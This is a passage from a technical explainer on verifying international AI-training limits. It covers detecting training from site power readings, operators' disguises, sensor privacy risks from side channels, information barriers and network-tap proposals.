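Next, a program looks for the best path through the map, choosing one frequency in each frame. A path gains the L value of every point it passes through and loses 1 for each step to a neighbouring frequency, 0.0625 hertz away. Its score is

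V = (sum of the L values − number of steps) / number of frames

The table shows an invented example with three frames and three frequencies.

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 hertz | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9375 hertz | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.8750 hertz | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A path that stays at 0.8750 hertz scores (3.0 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 1.2. A path that follows the strong signal to higher frequencies takes two steps and scores (3.0 + 2.9 + 2.8 − 2) / 3 ≈ 2.2. Random noise also produces some high values, but they are usually far apart in frequency, so a path connecting them loses more from the steps than it gains.

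With 23 frequencies and 36 frames, there are about 10^49 possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. At each frame, it keeps only the best path so far to each frequency, because a worse path to the same point can't lead to a better full path.

The program reports training when the score exceeds a threshold, set so that only 1% of the traces with inference as the main job cause a false alarm. The tracker found every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested, 1.5 hertz. The simple search for a peak found 98% of runs with no drift, 59% at a drift of 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4 hertz. A second fixed-frequency test, which works only if the beat stays in phase for the full five minutes, never found more than 3% of runs.

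Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark close to the best possible test, which was given the average frequency content of both simulated versions in advance. It detected every run, so the tracker's detection rate was at most four percentage points lower. These rates come from 200 traces of each kind. A threshold that flags 2 of 200 honest traces could have a true false-alarm rate of roughly 0.3% to 3.6%.

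Using one meter for the whole site also keeps false alarms low. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% chance of a false alarm in each one gives about three a day. Separate checks on thousands of GPUs would probably produce far more.

### What the meter must do

A power meter reports averages over short intervals, and averaging weakens a beat. If f is the frequency of the beat and τ the length of the interval in seconds, the beat shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

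|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

For a cadence of 0.9 hertz and an interval of half a second, πfτ is 1.41 and the fraction of the amplitude left after averaging is 0.99 / 1.41 ≈ 0.70. For an interval of one second, πfτ is 2.83 and the fraction is 0.31 / 2.83 ≈ 0.11. A cadence of exactly 1 hertz would disappear with one-second averages, because every reading would cover one full cycle. In the simulation, the tracker found 94% of training runs with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages.

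The meter must also take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Two readings a second can only represent frequencies up to 1 hertz correctly, so a beat at 1.3 hertz appears as one at 0.7 hertz, which the tracker still finds. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking readings would remove this beat, and would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

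Much existing data falls short of this. Summit's job records are ten-second averages, and Patel and colleagues measured rows of racks every two seconds. But suitable instruments are common on the grid. According to a technical report from NASPI, a North American grid measurement group, utilities have widely deployed phasor measurement units to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 hertz. Cheerla notes that these devices report 30 or 60 times a second.

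The range of frequencies to search may be a bigger problem than the meter. The tracker's lower limit of 0.3 hertz is one step every 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses steps of one to ten seconds for training on H100s, and Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B is 0.16 hertz. An ordinary large run could therefore have a step frequency below the tracker's range. Kimpson and colleagues note that an inspector could extend the range downwards with longer frames, since a 16-second frame would contain fewer than three 6.2-second steps, but they did not test this.

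### Disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues assumed an operator who knows the detector and its threshold but cannot tamper with the meter. They simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. The tracker found at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings, while the fixed-frequency tests missed up to 88% of runs.

Two of the three exceptions hid 24% and 12% of five-minute windows, but on a single A100 they made training take about 2.6 and 4.8 times as long. The third hid 55% of windows and did not slow the GPU. A variant of it hid 73%, the most of any disguise tested.

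These last two disguises instead make the model learn less from the same amount of data. To measure this, Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model, with 30 million weights, on 400 million tokens and calculated how many tokens ordinary training would have needed to reach the same result. The disguise that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more data than ordinary training, and the one that hid 73% needed 93% more. After they tuned the training settings separately for disguised and ordinary runs, the 93% fell to 81%.

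The most effective disguise roughly doubles the computation needed, which a state might accept. This estimate comes from a model thousands of times smaller than those an agreement would cover, and Kimpson and colleagues say the overhead could differ at larger scale. A more sophisticated calculation wouldn't help the inspector much. When the researchers replaced the single best path with a sum over all paths, detection of the strongest disguise rose only from 28% to 36%.

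### Evidence over a day

An inspector can combine the evidence from many windows of a long run. Kimpson and colleagues used a method that lets the inspector check the result at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. For each window, they calculated p, the share of 5,000 honest windows that scored at least as high, with the new window counted among them. They then multiplied a running total, which starts at 1, by

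e = 1 / (2√p)

| Share of honest windows that score as high (p) | The total is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,001 | 35 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 4 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.5 |

The inspector multiplies together a factor from each window and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows that both outscore all 5,000 honest ones are enough, because each contributes a factor of about 35, giving a product of about 1,250.

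On honest work, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the running total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever holding a thousand dollars. The chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring is therefore at most 0.1%, provided that the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the method raised three false alarms.

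Kimpson and colleagues applied the test to 200 simulated day-long runs for each of the two disguises that add no running time. It caught 68% of the runs with the weaker disguise within an hour and all of them within six hours. It caught 44% of the runs with the stronger disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

Misses clustered in particular runs, which is why 13% escaped. How well the disguise worked depended on the run's cadence, which stayed the same all day, so some runs triggered the detector hardly more often than honest inference. For 25 of the 200 runs, the running total tended to fall, so further monitoring would not have helped. If the test had instead had an independent 27% chance of detecting each window, a day would contain about 78 detections, compared with about three false alarms at an honest site, and every run would stand out.

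In these simulations, training began when monitoring began. An inspector who watches a site for months would detect later training more slowly, because the total typically shrinks by a fifth per window of honest work. After one honest day, it would be around 10^-24. If training then began, the total would need about 18 windows (an hour and a half) of the strongest possible evidence to reach 1,000, and a disguised run would take far longer. The inspector could restart the total every day, but each restart brings a new 0.1% chance of a false alarm, or about one false alarm every three years for each site.

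### Innocent look-alikes

The tracker detects a periodic signal, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a physics-style calculation that repeats a fixed cycle, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller that switches back and forth. They tested three more elaborate detectors, each of which combined several measures of the signal. The detectors separated training from inference perfectly, but each labelled at least 97% of the traces from the five simulated loads as training.

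This result follows partly from the simulation's design, because the researchers used the same model for some of the look-alikes as for training, with small changes or none. It still illustrates that no analysis of a power trace can distinguish two loads that produce the same trace.

Some look-alikes also occur on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues found a beat between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz on an A100, caused by the card's own power management. This should matter less across a data centre, because the controllers of separate cards are not synchronised. Inference may cause more serious confusion. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that servers dedicated to prefill, or processing a large queue of documents, could repeat the same work at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues measured a similar cycle when they held the number of requests constant, although it lasted about as long as a whole request.

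Gravitational-wave researchers keep a list of frequencies at which their own equipment is known to produce signals, and discard detections at those frequencies. An inspector could do the same for each data centre after a visit to study its hardware. However, the inspector would then also ignore signals from real training at the listed frequencies.

A site may also be allowed to run some training, such as fine-tuning or runs below a size limit. The meter would detect the beat of these runs too, but the beat alone doesn't show how large a run is. The simulation also gives little evidence on whether the meter could reveal a small hidden run. The tracker found runs that drew as little as 20% of the AI power, but other training and fine-tuning used the remaining 80%. The more elaborate detectors detected a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work. Kimpson and colleagues did not test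 a run that used a few percent of a large inference site's power.

### Power smoothing

Grid operators also want training's power swings removed, because generators and long power lines have natural frequencies at which a small, regular push can build up into a large oscillation. Large regions of a grid can swing against one another at less than 1 hertz, and neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 hertz. Together these frequencies cover most of the range of training cadences. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* cites an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty power plant in Florida, with swings of about 200 megawatts, caused oscillations until its operators disconnected it. A very large training run could exceed that. Some utilities have set limits. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, which supplies part of the south-eastern United States, allows a facility swings of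 at most 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 hertz.

Engineers have three main ways to smooth the load. Software can give the GPUs useless calculations during the low-power phase. The version tested in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* slowed training by less than 5%. The hardware in NVIDIA's GB200 systems can also hold each GPU above a minimum power. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, this used 10.5% more energy. Engineers can also install batteries or capacitors that charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while they compute, which wastes little energy. Companies already use such methods. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that fills in the low-power phases of real training jobs. It also warns that the smoothing built into some NVIDIA racks lasts only one to two years.

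Partial smoothing weakens the load's repeating pattern, but if the smoothing acts as a linear filter, the pattern keeps its original frequency (Gupta and Kekatos, 2026, *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads*). On the GB200, the minimum can't exceed 90% of rated power and short peaks can still reach 110%, so a swing of up to 20% of rated power can remain. One of Kimpson and colleagues' eight disguises also raised power during the low phase, and the tracker detected every run that used it.

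The simulations did not include a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. Such a battery would remove the beat from the meter's readings without slowing training. The inspector could respond by putting a second meter between the battery and the GPUs, where the swings are still present, or by metering the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to cancel the swings.

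How practical this is depends on where the battery is. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* recommends storage in each rack, partly because a failure would affect only that rack. With that design, the inspector would need meters inside the racks and would lose much of the advantage of a single meter outside. A second meter also can't undo smoothing done on the GPU itself with extra calculations, because those calculations and the training draw power through the same cable.

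### How close the simulation is to a real site

The training half of the model has some support from measurements. Ko and Zhu took its parameters from published studies of GPUs and data centres, and engineers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta told them the resulting traces matched their experience. But Ko and Zhu could not compare the traces with data from a large facility, because companies keep such data private. They describe the division of power between one main job and several small ones as an educated estimate.

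Kimpson and colleagues did not check the inference half of their simulation against any measurements, and its errors could make training look either easier or harder to detect than it is. The simulation treats the whole site as one large inference server whose power varies by 40% of its peak. The combined power of a hundred independent servers of the same kind would vary by only about 4%, which would make a training beat easier to find. In Patel and colleagues' production data, the largest rise in inference power within two seconds was 9% of the cluster's supply, so real inference power may well vary less than in the simulation. But the simulated users never send requests at regular intervals, and a real site that does scheduled work could have a false alarm rate above 1%.

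A single GPU cannot settle this, because it doesn't exchange gradients with other GPUs. On one A100, the beat amounted to only about 0.4% of the card's power. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured fine-tuning on up to 16 machines with four H100s each. They took ten readings a second, which is enough for the tracker, but the readings came from NVIDIA's software. If that software averages power over one second, it would shrink a 0.9-hertz beat to about a ninth of its size.

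Kimpson and colleagues plan to record multi-GPU training with an external meter. Records like Dominion's could provide another test, because utilities already measure working data centres fast enough. Researchers would also need the operator's logs for the same period, to know when the site was training models and when it was serving users.

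## Proposals for inspecting without learning the model's secrets

An inspector wants to know only whether a GPU is training, but a recording of its current also contains whatever else the current reveals. Attackers have recovered the layouts of networks, and some weights, from signals of the same kind, so an operator has good reason to refuse a sensor that might leak these. Baker and colleagues add that someone could build hidden functions for espionage or sabotage into the sensor.

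### What an operator could lose

The text that users send to a model may also be at risk. Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which part of each layer is made up of smaller networks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, for example, uses 4 of 32 for each token. The choice depends on the text, so a list of the chosen experts encodes information about the text.

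Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model on 100 million tokens to reconstruct text from the expert choices. On 32-token passages, its top prediction was correct for 91.2% of tokens. Adding noise lowered the accuracy but did not stop the attack.

Their model received the expert choices directly, but a real attacker would first have to obtain them. *MoEcho* (2025) describes four side channels that reveal when and where experts run on a CPU or GPU. The researchers used them to recover users' inputs and the models' replies from open models on their own servers. These side channels arise inside the processor, and it is an open question whether a coil on a power cable could pick up the same choices.

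A sensor on a GPU that serves users would also show how busy the service is, which a company may not want a foreign government to know.

### How much detail each purpose needs

The experiments so far give a rough idea of what an observer has to record for each purpose.

| Purpose | Readings per second | Length of recording | Place of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising training in a whole site's power (simulated) | 2 | Five minutes | The site's supply |
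| Recognising training from telemetry | 1 | 5 to 60 seconds | Inside the chip |
| Recognising training from supply current | 38,000 | Five seconds | The GPU's power cable |
| Naming the family of a known language model | 7 | Two minutes | Inside the chip |
| Recovering the sequence of layers | 10,000 to 47,000 | One run | The power cable, or an antenna metres away |
| Recovering weights | 5 billion or more | Up to 20 million runs | Beside a chip without its heatsink |

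The weights are probably safe from a slow coil, but that is an inference from what attackers needed, and nobody has tried the attack on an inspector's recordings. The coil that recognised training needed less than a hundred-thousandth of the sampling rate that weight recovery needed, and it sat behind regulators and capacitors that smooth out fast changes. However, correlation attacks average very weak signals over many runs, and an inspector's coil would stay in place for months. A GPU that takes 30 decode steps a second uses the same weights about 78 million times in a month, far more often than in any of the attacks. But the attackers knew the inputs to each run. An inspector normally would not, although one who sent prompts as an ordinary customer would know some of them.

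A recording fast enough to recognise training may also reveal a model's layout. The 38,000 readings a second that were enough to recognise training lie between the rates used in the two layer-recovery attacks. Those attacks mostly targeted image networks, and how much a supply-current recording reveals about a large language model is untested. Telemetry may also reveal a model's size. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's model Claude read telemetry and judged whether a GPU was training and how large the model it was running was.

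The recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp published could be used to test whether a meter can detect training without identifying the model. They cover 17 models, two of them mixtures of experts, and each AI recording is labelled with its model's name. A researcher could train a program to identify the model instead of the activity, then lower the sampling rate until it failed. If model training was still recognisable at that rate, a meter sampling at that rate might suit both sides. Picking a model from a known list is easier than describing an unfamiliar one, so the program's failure would suggest that the meter also hides the details of unfamiliar models.

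### Recording less

Slower meters may make the inspector's results less reliable when work is disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the 256-fold cut in sampling rate only on undisguised work. Their extra rule for the LoRA disguise recognises idle moments by high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz. A meter that takes 38,000 readings a second cannot record that tone, so the rule might mistake idle moments for updates.

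The operator is protected only if a physical filter removes fast changes before the meter takes its readings. Without a filter, those changes appear in the recording as slower ones, as they did in Kimpson's equipment. The operator can also take a filter apart and check it, which is easier than checking that the inspector's software discards readings.

Another way to record less is to keep only a few features of the signal. Gargiulo and Kulp's 30 features ignore its absolute strength, so they don't show how many watts the chip draws. But most of the protection probably comes from the small number of features, because the attacks on layouts rely more on the length and shape of each layer's signal than on its strength. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 16-bit readings a second, or 3.2 million bits a second. Twenty-five 16-bit features every five seconds come to 80 bits a second, too few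 to describe what each layer did. The features could still hold clues, such as the rate at which the signal repeats, which is one of Gargiulo and Kulp's features. During training, that rate gives the length of a step and so a hint of the model's size.

Both parties would still have to trust whatever device turns the full recording into features.

### A sealed classifier

Warhead inspections have the same problem, because radiation detectors can reveal a warhead's secrets to the inspectors. Cankaya describes two information barriers designed to prevent this. CIVET analyses the detector's data with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only a pass or fail. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

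Kimpson's signature check is small enough to run on a device of this kind. With his settings, each of its 500 trees makes at most eight comparisons per window, for a total of at most 4,000 once the features are computed.

Neither side can be sure what a chip does. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious function in a chip without adding or moving any parts, by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. According to him, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore proposes a setup that needs no jointly trusted chip. The operator, the inspector and a third party would each supply a computer, and the three computers would sit in the operator's building with no outside connection. They would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only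 if all three produced it. Optical splitters, which are little more than fused strands of glass, would give both sides a copy of everything that came out.

Cankaya designed this for records of network traffic, but a classifier for power readings could run in the same room. A computer rigged to disagree with the others could still leak one bit each time it did so, and the parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

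Sealing the reference recording also makes it harder to find fraud in it. Kimpson tested what happens if an operator secretly trains while the inspectors record declared work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the recording that set his threshold, which lasted about 28 minutes, made the monitor miss every window of a run in which training and inference shared the GPU without pausing. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work and still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a simple test run would not have exposed the fraud. Inspectors who cannot look at the recording need another way to make sure that nobody is training while they make it. The obvious way is to examine the code, which is more sensitive than the power readings that the barrier protects.

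A pass or fail result also doesn't help anyone find out why an alarm went off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes placing secure processors next to AI chips to check what they do, suggests a fallback. A representative of the inspector could look at the detailed records in a controlled room, watched by the operator, and take away only what they can remember. For power readings, this would protect weights well, since nobody can memorise millions of numbers, but an expert could easily remember the rough layout of a model. The proposal adds that an AI agent might one day replace the human representative and report only its conclusion.

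### Joint control of the sensor

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same sensor design, keep it as simple as possible, publish it and perhaps develop it together. The operator would watch the sensors being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. The sensors would have no internet connection, so they couldn't send data out and the inspector couldn't send a command to thousands of them at once. The inspectors would put the sensors in enclosures that reveal tampering and check some of them regularly. They would read the stored measurements on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

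Random samples work well here because their size does not depend on the number of sensors. If a share p of the sensors has hidden parts and an examination always finds them, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the sensors are compromised, examining a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the site has ten thousand sensors or a million. This assumes that the examination always detects a compromised sensor, which is doubtful against a state that can hide a function inside a chip. A coil with a simple filter and no chip would be easier to trust, but another device would still have to digitise and store its readings.

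The cost depends on the number of sensors. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and small error margins might require one sensor per chip. Precise measurement might also require adding a part between each chip and its power supply, which would change the server's design. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper and would reveal less about individual chips, which helps the operator, but it would also make a small hidden run harder to detect.

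### Shielding and noise

An operator who wants to keep a model secret has good reason to shield the racks with metal, filter the power lines and add electrical noise. These measures weaken or mask the signal for an inspector as much as for a thief. An inspector can put a sensor inside the shield, but then the operator has to trust the inspector's device next to the chips.

Inspection conflicts less with secrecy when the inspector and the thief need different parts of the signal. A filter on a power line has to let the mains current through, so it also passes slow changes. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that ordinary filters pass frequencies up to at least ten times that of the mains. During a training run, power use rises and falls about once a second, so a meter outside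 the building would still pick up this pattern but would miss much of the faster detail.

Noise may also hinder weight theft more than inspection. In correlation attacks, the number of runs an attacker must record grows with the square of the noise. Random noise ten times as strong would lengthen the recording for the largest BarraCUDA attack from ten days to almost three years. The swings between the phases of a training step are much larger than the traces of single weights, so some level of noise may hide the weights but leave the training visible, though nobody has looked for one.

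If the operator controls the noise, an inspector cannot tell noise that protects a model from noise that hides a training run, unless the agreement fixes how much the operator may add and when. Having the inspector generate the noise would solve this, because the inspector would know the noise exactly and could subtract it. According to MIRI, ordinary commercial radios have already cancelled a jammer's noise in this way. This noise would keep outsiders from reading the signal but would not protect the operator from the inspector.

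### Side channels in larger verification schemes

Most proposals for checking AI agreements rely on re-running some of the work. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early example that Baker's team and Scher and Thiergart build on. In their accounts, the operator declares what it computed, and the inspector repeats random pieces of it on trusted computers to see whether the results match. This can confirm that the declared work is real, but it doesn't show whether the chips also did something else.

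Baker and colleagues propose using analog sensors to close this gap. The sensors are one of six layers, alongside security features inside the chips, network taps, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The inspector uses them to look for declared work that ran suspiciously slowly, chips that used more power than the declared work needs, and signals that differ from what that work should produce. They see two difficulties in matching signals. An operator might find a faster way to do the declared work that gives the same signal, and use the time saved for something else. The inspector also has to know what signal to expect, which may mean running the operator's workload on a trusted cluster.

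The cluster in this scheme would hold the operator's model, data and code, so it poses a much greater risk to the operator's secrets than the sensor does. Both sides would guard the cluster. The inspector would supply and run the computers, and the operator would control the room around them and check everything that left the room. Scher and Thiergart say that computing infrastructure both sides trust would be hard to achieve.

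Most laboratory tests aim to recognise training from power readings, but both reports give this only a supporting role. Baker and colleagues put it among 15 supplementary methods because its results are too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of development. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult against a state, though perhaps feasible if the inspectors get temporary access to the code. They prefer to limit the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, which requires no sensor on the chips. The group can then send and receive text but cannot exchange gradients with other groups fast enough for efficient training. The inspector learns almost nothing about the model.

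Network taps offer a more detailed check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes of the traffic, short numbers that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal it. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the traffic. The inspector could then pick hashes at random and require the operator to feed the matching traffic into a sealed facility, which would repeat the computation and check it. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random picks would catch at least one 96% of the time.

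This scheme treats side channels as a leak. The taps are meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed, not to stop an operator from running it. They fail at this if data can leave by another route, so MIRI proposes enclosures, filters, added noise and surprise inspections to close off other routes. The parts would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster, not counting guards and inspections. The aim is to limit the leak to a few thousand bits a second, because stopping it completely would be much harder. At 5,000 bits a second, leaking a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years. MIRI describes the design as the result of a three-week study, and nobody has built it.

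In Cankaya's wider plan, analog sensors only guard the enclosures and send the inspector nothing except an alarm. He doubts that knowing the split between training and inference would be enough to catch hidden AI development, and he wants evidence of every pass through a model. That is reasonable for rules about how people use a model, but more than a simple ban on large training runs requires. A power meter might be enough for such a ban, and it would be ready sooner than a sealed facility.

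The two approaches could interfere with each other. An enclosure that keeps data from escaping also keeps an outside antenna from picking up the GPUs' signals. A coil inside the enclosure needs its own way to send out readings, which the guards would have to check for leaks like any other cable.

### Who does the work

Few people work on this. Baker led the RAND report on the six layers and co-authored both studies that Kimpson's team published in October 2026. Gabriel Kulp contributed to the RAND report, to the coil experiments with Simone Gargiulo and to the attack on expert choices, so he has worked on both sides of the privacy conflict. Scher, Thiergart and Cankaya wrote their overviews at MIRI. The research programme MATS supported the work of Kimpson, who is at the University of Melbourne, and Pivotal Research supported Gargiulo. Cankaya's network-tap proposal lists MATS, the Oxford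 Hardware AI Governance Lab and SaferAI among its authors' affiliations. Cankaya says that a shortage of people and the lack of a shared vision are holding the field back.

Both coil studies relied on Amodo Design, an engineering company that hosts GPUs fitted with sensors under the name Side Channel Cloud. Researchers can use them without buying a data-centre GPU or an expensive oscilloscope. Amodo also works on network taps and on ways to prove that a computer's memory is empty. Both studies measured the same type of GPU at the same host with the same model of coil, so the second is a weaker check on the first than an experiment in another laboratory would be.

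Academic specialists in side channels have taken some part in this work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Its authors include Stjepan Picek and Shivam Bhasin, who with Batina wrote *CSI Neural Network*, which describes an attack that recovered weights from microcontrollers. Their expertise shows in the discussion of tampering, which treats side channels as a way to attack a chip's security features and calls for better protection against them. Baker and colleagues also included hardware-security experts in their 18 interviews.

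Ganji, a hardware-security academic, co-wrote the study of timed puzzles, but nobody from the teams behind *CSI Neural Network*, BarraCUDA or the cable-sensor attack is credited on the tests that tried to detect training. In those tests, the same people built the detectors and designed the disguises. Side-channel researchers have spent more than two decades learning how to hide a computation from a probe and how to defeat such hiding, and a government that wanted to cheat would hire people like them. Baker and colleagues list independent attempts to break the proposed systems among the field's open tasks. They suggest that companies or intelligence agencies could organise these attempts, or that the US standards institute NIST could run a public contest.
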